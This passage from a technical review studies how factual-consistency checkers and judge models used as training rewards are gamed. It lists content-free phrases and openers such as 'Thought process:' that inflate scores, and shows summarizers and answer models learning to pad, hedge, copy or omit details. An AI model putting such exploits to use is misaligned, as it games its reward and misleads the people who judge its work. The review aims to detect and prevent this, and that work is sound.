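The researchers first separated easy cases from hard ones. They trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. A case was easy if the network was confidently right, hard if it was confidently wrong, and medium if it was uncertain. Every checker did best on the easy cases. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the rest, while the newer checkers did better on the medium cases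 but still had trouble with the hard ones. Some of that drop may come from labeling mistakes, because an easy case with the wrong human label ends up in the hard group. Even so, a checker's average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on cases where surface features are misleading.

Next, Ramprasad and Wallace took faulty summaries that people had minimally corrected, and had a GPT-4 model make harmless changes to the faulty versions, such as paraphrasing, reordering, simplifying, shortening and swapping in synonyms. A good checker's score should rise after the correction and stay the same after the harmless changes. Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not rise meaningfully after corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless changes, and some checkers' scores changed more after these than after a real correction. MiniCheck and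 UniEval often gave lower scores when a sentence used a negation to say the same thing. The GPT-4 model may have introduced a few errors that went unnoticed, since Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of its edits.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised every score except those from QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by as much as fixing the error would have. A checker is right to accept the added sentence because it is faithful to the source. But the sentence should not make up for an error elsewhere in the summary, and this matters especially when the score is used for training.

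Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated most of these edits on summaries of court judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. The largest MiniCheck model's scores barely changed under most of them, but negation still caused problems, especially for court judgments. They also looked at general claims, meaning sentences that resemble many parts of the source. These scored lower than specific claims for judgments and stories, but many checkers scored them higher for the computer science papers. Without human labels, it is hard to tell whether the checkers were wrong or the general claims really had less support. Either way, a developer can't assume that a checker that marks down generic text in one domain will do so in another.

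Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores with text that has no content. For each checker, they took the top-scoring fifth of summaries and looked for word pairs unusually common there. This led them to the phrase "the document discusses", which isn't a complete sentence. They also wrote a sentence that only asserts entailment: "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

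On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which use a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Llama-7B. The table shows examples that Ramprasad and Wallace picked for their large effects. The last column gives the average of the two separate scores.

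| Checker | Original summary | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the average of the sentence scores, so the phrase works by diluting the bad sentence. Using the lowest sentence score instead would prevent that, but it would also penalize length, as whole-text checks do. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the average, so changing the averaging alone might not be enough. Ramprasad and Wallace also report that most of the specialized checkers respond to a hedge such as "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ."

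A checker's scores on such strange input matter even though nobody built it for that input. Ramprasad and Wallace point out that people present these metrics as measuring consistency between any document and any summary, which leaves it unclear what normal input would be. The scores matter even more when the checker serves as a reward, because training makes high-scoring text more common, whether or not it resembles the text the checker was trained on.

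### Language models as checkers

GPT-4o-mini did best in these tests. It gave higher scores to corrected summaries, and its scores changed little with harmless edits and hardly at all with the content-free phrases. But it sometimes judged a summary by facts from its training instead of by the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles and versions altered to support a false claim. With the original articles, GPT-4o-mini preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. With the altered articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world, the rate rose to about 3%.

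The effect can be much larger when the altered fact is well known. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked thirteen language models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not fix this.

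Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the weakness, and larger open models still had it. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the main comparison. The Qwen-3-30B version trained to reason before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem may grow with stronger models, but it bases this on GPT-5.2's results on other tasks, not on how GPT-5.2 performed as a grader.

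More recent judges show a small bias. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, 2026) had models turn true, fictional and altered facts into sentences, then compared judges' faithfulness scores with people's. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored sentences about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, and sentences about altered facts 0.16 points higher. The penalty for altered facts was more than three times as large in DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores as in Kimi K3's. DeepSeek's agreement with people, where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 on the examples used to refine its prompt and 0.35 on new ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.78 and 0.76. A developer who adjusts a judge's prompt should therefore keep some human labels aside for the final test.

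A checker that resists one empty phrase may still accept others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

They then submitted such openers to other judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, "Thought process:" passed as a correct answer 73% of the time with Llama 3 70B, 29% with GPT-4o, 3.4% with OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% with Claude 4. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate for o1 was 10.8%. GPT-4o accepted even a blank space 9.4% of the time on the first set.

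Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped, but taking a majority vote or asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. The most effective fix was to train the judge on empty answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, all labeled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Judges trained on this data almost never accepted such openers, even ones they had not seen in training, and the smaller judge agreed with human graders as closely as before.

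Scores track errors more closely when a language model splits an answer into claims for checking than when it grades the whole answer at once. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions and wrote five versions of each answer with progressively more errors. They then measured how well each checker's scores reproduced that order. A result of −1 is perfect, because scores should fall as errors increase. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86 as a direct judge and −0.94 when it split the answer into claims for an NLI classifier to check. They did not test harmless edits, and they point out that a checker can track errors closely and still reward empty additions. Content-free phrases misled the same kind of component as this NLI classifier, so the pipeline needs to be tested on harmless edits as well as on errors.

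*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates several of these tests automatically. Some reverse the meaning of a response, which should change the verdict. Others change the response's layout or paraphrase, expand or compress it, and the verdict should stay the same.

### A test set for the whole reward

A test set for a training reward should include the empty texts that the policy might learn to produce. For the Harwick news item, seven short texts cover the main cases. The table shows how many claims an atomic splitter might find in each text, along with two possible rewards, factual precision and F1@4, which gives full recall for four supported claims. The scores assume that the checker makes one mistake, accepting the self-congratulating sentence from Ramprasad and Wallace's test as a supported claim.

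| Text | Wording | Supported claims | Precision | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Cracked cables have closed the Harwick footbridge. Repairs should take six weeks, and a free ferry will run meanwhile. | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faulty | The Harwick footbridge has closed because of cracked cables. Repairs should take six months. | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Corrected | The Harwick footbridge has closed because of cracked cables. Repairs should take six weeks. | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
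| Copied opening | The Harwick footbridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracked cables. | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Generic | A bridge has closed, and repairs will take some time. | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Hedged | The Harwick footbridge may have closed, possibly because of its cables, and repairs could take weeks. | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Padded | The faulty summary, followed by "The summary entails the information the document discusses." | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

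A sound reward must satisfy these comparisons:

- good above corrected, and corrected above faulty
- good above the copied opening
- corrected above generic, and corrected above hedged
- padded no higher than faulty

Precision gives five of the texts the same perfect score. F1@4 ranks the good summary first and the generic one below the corrected one, but it doesn't distinguish the hedged summary from the corrected one. Both metrics reward the padding.

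A better checker would remove the reward for this padding, but it would still accept the hedged summary, since the news item supports it. If the checker misjudges single claims, it needs to be replaced or trained further on empty text like that used by Zhao and colleagues. If its verdicts are right but the resulting ranking is wrong, the reward needs another term, such as one for specificity.

The list doesn't rank the generic summary against the faulty one. In a medical setting, a vague summary may be better than one with a wrong dose, but the reverse could be true in a search tool. Whoever builds the reward should decide which ranks higher before seeing any scores. A second padded version, ending with "About 900 people cross the bridge each day", is also worth testing. It adds a real detail, so it may score above the faulty summary, but it must stay below the corrected one. For checkers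 that work claim by claim, the padding can also be repeated or obvious claims, like those in the adversarial biographies in *CORE*.

The developer should draw the sources from the same domain as the training data and count the violations of each comparison. An average difference can look acceptable even if the order is wrong for one source in ten. If 60 randomly chosen sources produce no violations of a comparison, the developer can rule out a violation rate above 5% with about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 sources with no violations.

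Language models can write most of the variants. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators blindly compare machine-written errors with errors written by an expert, and 82.5% of the comparisons ended in a tie. But the evaluators often disagreed and the comparison covered only 20 questions, so someone should still read a sample of the variants.

If the checker is a language model, some of the sources should contradict facts it learned in training. The developer can change a famous date in an article, then write one summary with the new date and one with the real date. The checker must give the summary with the new date a higher score. An article about an invented bridge would not work for this test, because the model learned nothing about the bridge that the article could contradict.

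### Trying the reward on sampled answers

Hand-written texts cover only the exploits someone has thought of, but a best-of-n trial can find others. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, warn that a metric that needs no human-written reference can itself guide a search for the highest-scoring output. A developer can run such a search before training to preview how a model might exploit the checker.

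For each of about a hundred prompts, the starting model writes $n$ responses and the developer selects the one with the highest reward. People then compare it with a randomly chosen response to the same prompt, without seeing the scores. The developer repeats this for larger values of $n$ and records the selected responses' length, number of supported claims and amount of copying. If the reward is sound, people should prefer the selected responses, by a margin that grows with $n$. If the reward rises but the preference stalls or reverses, the developer can usually find out why by reading the selected responses.

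The size of $n$ matters because exploits may be rare at first. If the starting model produces one with probability $p$, and it always gets the highest score, it wins with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p = 0.01$, at least one such response appears for 15% of prompts at $n = 16$, 47% at $n = 64$ and 92% at $n = 256$. A trial with only four responses per prompt would probably miss the problem.

A response that the starting model almost never writes will not turn up even at $n = 256$. The policy in Zhao and colleagues' failed run ended up answering "Solution", which an ordinary model would rarely do, and some checkers fail only after training has begun. The developer can partly cover this gap by adding the copied, generic, hedged and padded texts to the sampled responses for each source. If one of them scores highest, the reward favours moving the policy towards it, however unlikely it is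 at the start.

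## Copying the source and leaving out details

A model that writes from a source document can raise its entailment reward by copying the document's sentences or by leaving out details that might fail the entailment check. Roit and colleagues tested both effects in a controlled experiment. They trained summarizers with an entailment reward and a KL penalty, but no reward for being informative, and recorded length, copying and human ratings before and after training.

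### Training a summarizer on entailment alone

Roit and colleagues ran most of their experiments on XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC news articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as the summary, and the rest serves as the source. The opening sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so only about a fifth of the summaries follow from their source. A model that learns to imitate these summaries also learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues first trained T5, a Google language model, to imitate them, and then continued with reinforcement learning.

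The weight $\alpha$ of the KL term determines how strongly the ideal policy favors summaries that the classifier accepts. That policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by its entailment probability raised to the power 9 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and the power 4 when $\alpha = 0.2$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two summaries, one with an entailment probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5 because it includes a doubtful detail. The ideal policy favors the first by about 200 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

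The table shows results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source, and density is roughly the average length of the copied passages. The last three rows are human ratings of summaries of 100 articles, with three raters per summary.

| | Before | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
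| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

The gap between the last two columns is not the effect of $\alpha$ alone, because the two runs also used different sampling temperatures during training (0.3 with $\alpha = 0.2$, 1.0 with $\alpha = 0.1$). A higher temperature makes the model's word choices more random. In separate tests, a higher temperature and a smaller $\alpha$ each raised entailment.

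Copying rose only slightly, and the summaries improved on every quality that people rated except comprehensibility, which was already near 99%. A question-based metric that was not part of the reward also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. Filtering the training data with the same classifier, without reinforcement learning, raised the share of summaries that people found fully supported to only 31.3%.

Raters were still far stricter than the classifier. They rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the $\alpha = 0.1$ model by majority vote, and 28 of those contained a small invention such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, so training did not push the model to remove the additions.

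The same training had much less effect on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries. Entailment rose from 94.1% to 99.4%, and average length fell from 27.7 words to 26.6. The starting model was already faithful by the classifier's standard, so leaving out details could raise its score only slightly.

### Is omission caution or gaming?

The XSum summaries may be shorter because the model stopped making unsupported claims, or because it dropped anything risky, including details that the article supports. There is good evidence for the first explanation. Raters judged only 27% of the starting model's summaries fully supported, so most contained something that should have been removed.

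Roit and colleagues also followed 200 articles through the $\alpha = 0.2$ run and found 60 for which the classifier's verdict on the summary changed between checkpoints, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 cases the new summary dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or a reason. In 13 it replaced a specific description with a broader one, as when two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had instead "returned to Earth". Another 16 changed the main claim and 8 replaced one participant or object with another, with some summaries in more than one group. Up to two-thirds of the changes therefore made the summary logically weaker, which an entailment reward favors.

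The sample contains only changes that flipped the verdict, so it can't show how often the model cut a detail that the article supported. If the model removed a correct date from a summary that was already entailed, the verdict stayed the same and the summary didn't enter the sample.

The human ratings have the same gap. Raters judged whether a summary captured the main idea and whether it was concise, which the instructions defined as having no details beyond the key information. Dropping a correct but secondary detail can't lower the main-idea rating and may raise the conciseness rating. That standard is reasonable for a one-sentence news summary, but it would miss harmful omissions in a summary of a patient's record, where a secondary detail may be an allergy.

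The gaming is clear in the smallest model, which has 220 million parameters. Under the same settings as the larger models at $\alpha = 0.2$, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the reference summaries while its entailment rate kept rising. The summaries from the 770-million- and 11-billion-parameter models changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger policy can satisfy both parts of the objective at once, and that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which increases the KL penalty on them. They tested neither explanation. In their main results, a small model trained at the lower temperature still averaged 17.7 words per summary, so the outcome at this size seems to depend heavily on settings or on when training stops.

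To find out which reading fits a particular model, a developer can compare its summaries with the starting model's summaries of the same articles, list the details that disappeared, and check each against the source. Removing unsupported details corrects the summary, but removing supported ones makes it worse unless a length limit forced the choice and something more important took their place.

### Measuring copying against a control

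Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined coverage and density. A program reads the summary from left to right and marks, at each point, the longest run of words that also occurs in the source. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of these fragments, $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment and $|S|$ the number in the summary, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|^2.$$

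A ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. Density squares the length of each fragment, which gives long fragments more weight. The first sentence of the Harwick news item, copied whole, has a coverage of 1 and a density of 11. The good summary from the test set ("Cracked cables have closed the Harwick footbridge...") has a coverage of 0.79 but a density of only 2.6 when capitals and punctuation are ignored.

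Coverage alone is weak evidence of copying, since a summary could rearrange the source's words into a false statement and still have a coverage of 1. In the XSum experiment, coverage rose by six points while density stayed below one, so the model was using more of the article's words without copying passages from it. Roit and colleagues think coverage rose because the model invented fewer names and places.

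Durmus and colleagues observed in 2020 that models make more factual errors as their sentences become more abstractive, meaning worded differently from the source. A method that only makes a model copy more will therefore look like an improvement. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed comparing each system with a control that copies equally often. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of the human-written summaries, which is the share of a summary's words that come from the source. They then trained one model on each group, without trying to improve faithfulness. On Gigaword, a set of news sentences with headlines, coverage rose from 50% for the most abstractive model to 87% for the most extractive, and the share of output that people judged faithful rose from 72% to 89%.

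These four points form a curve, and a system shows what the paper calls effective faithfulness only if it lies above that curve. The table applies this test to the paper's Gigaword results, with the control's value read off a straight line between neighboring points. Loss truncation ignores training examples that the model predicts very poorly. The DAE method trains only on words that a faithfulness checker accepts. The selector takes one summary from each of the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that a trained classifier labels faithful.

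| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at equal coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE method | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and the DAE method both beat ordinary training, but neither beats the control. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from more extractive output, but their figures support a narrower claim. Loss truncation gained 3.8 points, and along the control line, its extra coverage accounts for only about 0.6 of them. Copying therefore explains little of this particular gain, although a developer could have done equally well by choosing more extractive training summaries and ignoring faithfulness. With 200 rated summaries per system, gaps of two or three points, including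 the selector's lead, could be sampling error. On their second dataset, how-to articles from wikiHow, the selector and the DAE method were above the line and loss truncation was below it.

The trade-off can be avoided. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to choose among the four candidate summaries for each Gigaword article, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, at a coverage of only 64%. Nearly every article had a faithful candidate, so the missing part was a reliable way to recognize it.

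A developer could build a similar control for a model trained by reinforcement learning. They would prompt the starting model to stay closer to the source's wording, vary how strongly the prompt asks for this, and have people rate the results. If the trained model is no more faithful than the prompted one at equal coverage, the training has not improved faithfulness beyond what prompting can achieve.

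### Copied sentences can still mislead

A checker that works correctly accepts any sentence copied whole from the source, but a set of copied sentences can still mislead a reader. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled from sentences or sentence parts of 100 news articles. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

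The most common problem, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. Another 10.7% contained a linking word or sentence part without the context it needs, as when a summary opens with "But they do leave their trash." In 3.9% a reference pointed to the wrong thing, and in 1.1% the joined pieces stated a false connection. One summary of an article about Mount Everest placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. In the remaining category, 4.9% of summaries misled through their selection of material.

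Only the wrong references and false connections break entailment, and they affected at most 5% of the summaries. The source still supports a summary that has only the other problems, so even a perfect entailment check would pass it. The existing metrics mostly missed both kinds of problem. Their correlations with the total number of problems were 0.11 for FactCC, 0.05 for DAE and 0.17 for QuestEval, where 1 would be perfect.

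Zhang and colleagues built a metric for these problems, ExtEval, which reached 0.54. One part of it compares what a pronoun refers to in the article and in the summary. This part flagged 32 errors, of which 28 were real, but it missed more than half of the errors people had found.

The rate for a language model that copies will probably be lower than 30%, because it can choose whole passages and fix the transitions between them. In the study, taking an article's first three sentences caused the fewest problems. The two systems that picked fragments for their word overlap with a human-written summary had the most, which is a reason for caution about using overlap as the second term in a reward.

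### Answers written from retrieved passages

Roit and colleagues' summarizer barely copied, but models that answer questions from retrieved passages can respond to a similar reward quite differently. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this setting, called retrieval-augmented generation, in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. A search step supplies several passages, the model writes a long answer from them, and the reward is the share of the answer's sentences that a checker finds supported.

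They call a sentence copied if enough of its words lie inside word-for-word matches with the passages, and authored otherwise. Let $\rho$ be the share of copied sentences in an answer, $s_c$ the rate at which copied sentences have support, and $s_a$ the rate for authored ones. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Copied sentences pass more often than ones the model writes itself, so the model can raise $R$ by copying more, even if the sentences it still writes are no more reliable. In one dataset labeled by people, 12.2% of newly written sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model could raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying everything. Since the labels come from people, a more accurate checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy.

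Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on this reward. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several short answers. A sentence is "empty" if the checker would accept it given only the question, and "answers found" is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the text. All columns except "words" are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Answers found | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
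|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

With plain GRPO, the model came close to the maximum reward by producing responses of about 14 words that were mostly copied from the source and contained far fewer of the correct answers. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the responses became shorter and less informative. Penalizing copying directly did the most harm, as the model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. DPO also increased copying, though by less when the two responses in each training pair copied about equally.

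The KL-penalized run resembles the XSum experiment, in which the KL penalty was always on. In both, copying hardly changed and average length fell by about 18% (at $\alpha = 0.1$ on XSum). Copying probably stayed stable because the ideal policy reweights what the starting model already writes. The XSum summarizer was trained on highly abstractive summaries and rarely produced copied passages that the reward could favor, while Qwen already took more than a third of its words from the passages. A starting model that copies freely will probably copy more after training, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

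GRPO contributes to the problem because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Among sentences whose probability it changed, it made 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the authored ones with real support more likely. It also made 58.8% of the empty ones more likely, because they often appeared in answers with high rewards.

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately and gives credit only if the sentence isn't copied, isn't empty and is supported by the passages. The method compares each sentence with the others in the group of answers, so a sentence without credit always gets the lowest advantage. In tests of four models on five datasets, the error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported sentences in the model's own words. Two language-model judges rated the full answers about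 equal to the starting model's, and they didn't prefer any of the other trained models to the starting model.

The method treats a copied sentence as no better than an invented one, which is wrong where exact wording matters, as in a dosage instruction or a contract clause. The copying test also depends on unbroken runs of words, so a policy might learn to pass it by changing one word in every few. A developer who uses the method should check the trained model's answers for such near-copies and exempt clearly marked quotations from the test.

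### Comparing the summary with a reference

Question-answering checks can also discourage omission, because the questions can come from a reference that a person wrote. Gunasekara and colleagues built a reward like this in 2021. As Roit and colleagues describe it, one set of questions comes from the generated summary and tests whether its content agrees with the reference. A second set comes from the reference and tests whether the summary includes the same content, so a summary loses points if it drops an important fact.

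Stability was another reason to use references. In *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) developed a faster question-based score and used it in contrastive training, which teaches a model to tell good examples from bad ones. The score can work without a reference, but Roit and colleagues report that the method needed comparisons with reference summaries to stay stable. This may be because the questions are generated from the summary being graded, so a model can learn to write summaries that produce easy questions.

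A reward for matching reference summaries also rewards any unsupported details in them. In Roit and colleagues' study, people judged only 23.6% of XSum's reference summaries fully supported by their articles, a slightly lower share than for summaries from the model trained on them. References are a better guide when someone has checked them against the source, or when the reward uses them only to decide which facts matter and checks the facts against the article.

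A related approach ranks candidate summaries by two metrics at once. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) combined the metrics so that they would not conflict during training. FactCC scores rose by up to 6 points on XSum and 11 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, while abstractiveness and similarity to the references did not fall. FactCC tends to give copied text higher scores, but copying is unlikely to explain the gain because the summaries remained as abstractive as before.

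### Requiring a known set of claims

If a developer knows in advance which facts an output should contain, the reward can measure omission directly. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gives the model an instruction and a list of short claims. The model must include every claim and add no others in the full setting, and may use only the relevant ones in the partial setting.

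Let $C$ be the claims given and $C'$ the claims found in the response. Precision is the share of $C'$ that matches something in $C$, and recall is the share of $C$ that matches something in $C'$. The full setting uses their harmonic mean, F1. The partial setting uses precision alone, so it doesn't penalize leaving claims out. Unlike recall at $K$, this recall can't be raised by adding other true claims, because only the claims in $C$ count.

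A match also requires the two claims to mean the same thing. This is stricter than entailment and removes the reward for vagueness, as long as the verifier applies it properly. Suppose the list for the Harwick news item has four claims: the footbridge has closed, cracked cables are the cause, repairs should take six weeks, and a free ferry will run. The generic summary "A bridge has closed, and repairs will take some time" has perfect precision under entailment. Under this rule, neither of its claims matches the list, so its F1 is zero. The corrected summary from the earlier test set, which has three of the four claims, gets 0.86.

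He and colleagues used this setup to build training pairs for DPO. They started with a good response and its claims, removed some claims at random, and had a model write a second response from the shorter list. The original response is better when the input is the full list, because the second one omits claims. This comparison can teach the model to include what it is given. If the input is the shorter list, the second response is better because the original contains unsupported claims, so the same two texts can also teach the model not to add claims.

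Which response in a pair is preferred depends on how much the removed claims mattered. A reference model estimates how probable the end of each response is, given only the instruction. If this probability is much lower for the shorter response than for the original, the original is preferred, so that training doesn't favor responses that have lost something essential.

Training Llama 3.1 8B first on ordinary examples in this format and then on the pairs raised its average F1 from 69.1% to 91.0% in the full setting, and its precision from 73.6% to 93.3% in the partial setting. On ASQA, with claims taken from retrieved passages, it found 61.5% of the correct short answers, up from 52.5%. Its answers became more complete as they became more strictly grounded, whereas Pham and colleagues' plain GRPO run on the same dataset lost answers as its reward rose.

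A response can still get full marks by copying. He and colleagues tested this with responses that paste the claims together, which guarantees a perfect score. A separate model that rates instruction following gave these pasted lists an average of 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the original Llama and 3.92 for the trained model. On short XSum summaries, the lists scored 1.06, and the trained model scored slightly below the original because it had trouble keeping to the requested 20 to 25 words. A reward based on a claim list therefore needs a second score for how well the response does the task, including whether it meets the length requirement.

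Someone must also supply the list of claims. In the full setting, He and colleagues extracted it from existing good responses, so any fact missing from those responses counts as an unwanted addition. This approach suits tasks where the required content is known in advance, such as rewriting a text or turning a checked set of findings into a report. It suits open-ended summarization less well, because choosing the claims is most of that task.

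## Stating the obvious and repeating it

A model asked to write a biography without a source text has nothing to copy, but it can still raise its factual precision by adding claims that the checker will almost certainly accept. In *CORE*, Jiang and colleagues tuned models to do this, measured how far the score rose, and built a filter that removes obvious and repeated claims before the checker counts them.

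### Biographies without content

Jiang and colleagues first wrote two kinds of bad biography by hand for five people. One kind contains only trivial facts, such as "Song Kang won't live forever." The other repeats an easy fact, or lists the alternatives when a fact is uncertain. One example states in twenty different ways that Adil Rami plays football.

Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, then wrote more texts in each style about roughly 1,000 people. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these texts, pairing each text with FActScore's ordinary request for a biography. The tuned models therefore wrote empty biographies without being asked to.

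Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for its trivial ones and 78.0% for its repetitive ones. GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 82.2%, making them far more factual by this metric than Mistral's normal ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because repetition helps only if a model can produce at least one true fact about the person, whereas trivial claims require no such knowledge.

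The attack raised scores less where normal answers already scored well. Trivial text raised Mistral's score from 79.9% to 86.7% on descriptions of places, but only from 83.4% to 83.6% on medical questions. This fits the earlier argument that the incentive to write trivial text is strongest on subjects where the model's answers are least accurate.

A policy can keep its real content and still benefit from padding. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, extracted the supported claims, and had GPT-3.5 falsify each one with a probability of one half. They then had GPT-4o merge the claims into a coherent text and appended sentences from the tuned models. The corrupted biographies outscored the clean originals after fewer than ten repetitive sentences were added.

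Edith Marlow's biography gives a similar figure. In the original, 14 of 20 claims are supported, a precision of 0.70. Suppose someone keeps only those 14 and falsifies seven of them, which lowers precision to 0.50. Adding ten obvious claims raises it to 17 out of 24, or 0.71, just above the original.

Ordinary detail can also hide errors. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked precision claim by claim in answers that got the key information wrong, and found that it started low and rose as the answers went on.

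*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point about an algorithm that outputs strings one at a time. The algorithm can have a low error rate per step even if a large fraction of its distinct strings are wrong, as long as it repeats the correct ones more often. For example, if it states four true claims ten times each and six false claims once each, its precision is 0.87, although only 40% of the distinct claims are true.

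As with F1@20, rewarding detail as well as precision increases the gain from padding. The reward that Chen and colleagues used adds $F/(T+1)$ to a multiple of $\log(1+F)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. VeriScore supplies these counts and still credits repeated claims, so adding 20 restatements of a true fact to Marlow's original biography would raise the first term from 0.67 to 0.83 and the logarithm from 2.7 to 3.6. Only the remaining term, for which a language model compares the response with a reference answer, could penalize the padding.

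### Repetition that nobody taught

Jiang and colleagues trained their models on examples of empty text, but reward training can produce such text without any examples. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a 0.7-billion-parameter T5 model to write a short explanation before answering a question. Their algorithm samples explanations, sorts them into bins by reward, and trains the model to associate a special token with each bin. At test time, the model is given the token for the top bin so that it writes the kind of text that scored best.

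Researchers training a small language model to write explanations for yes-or-no questions wanted to reward factual correctness. Their fact-checker was too slow because it needed a web request for every score, so they asked a larger model whether each explanation was correct and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. The small model began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

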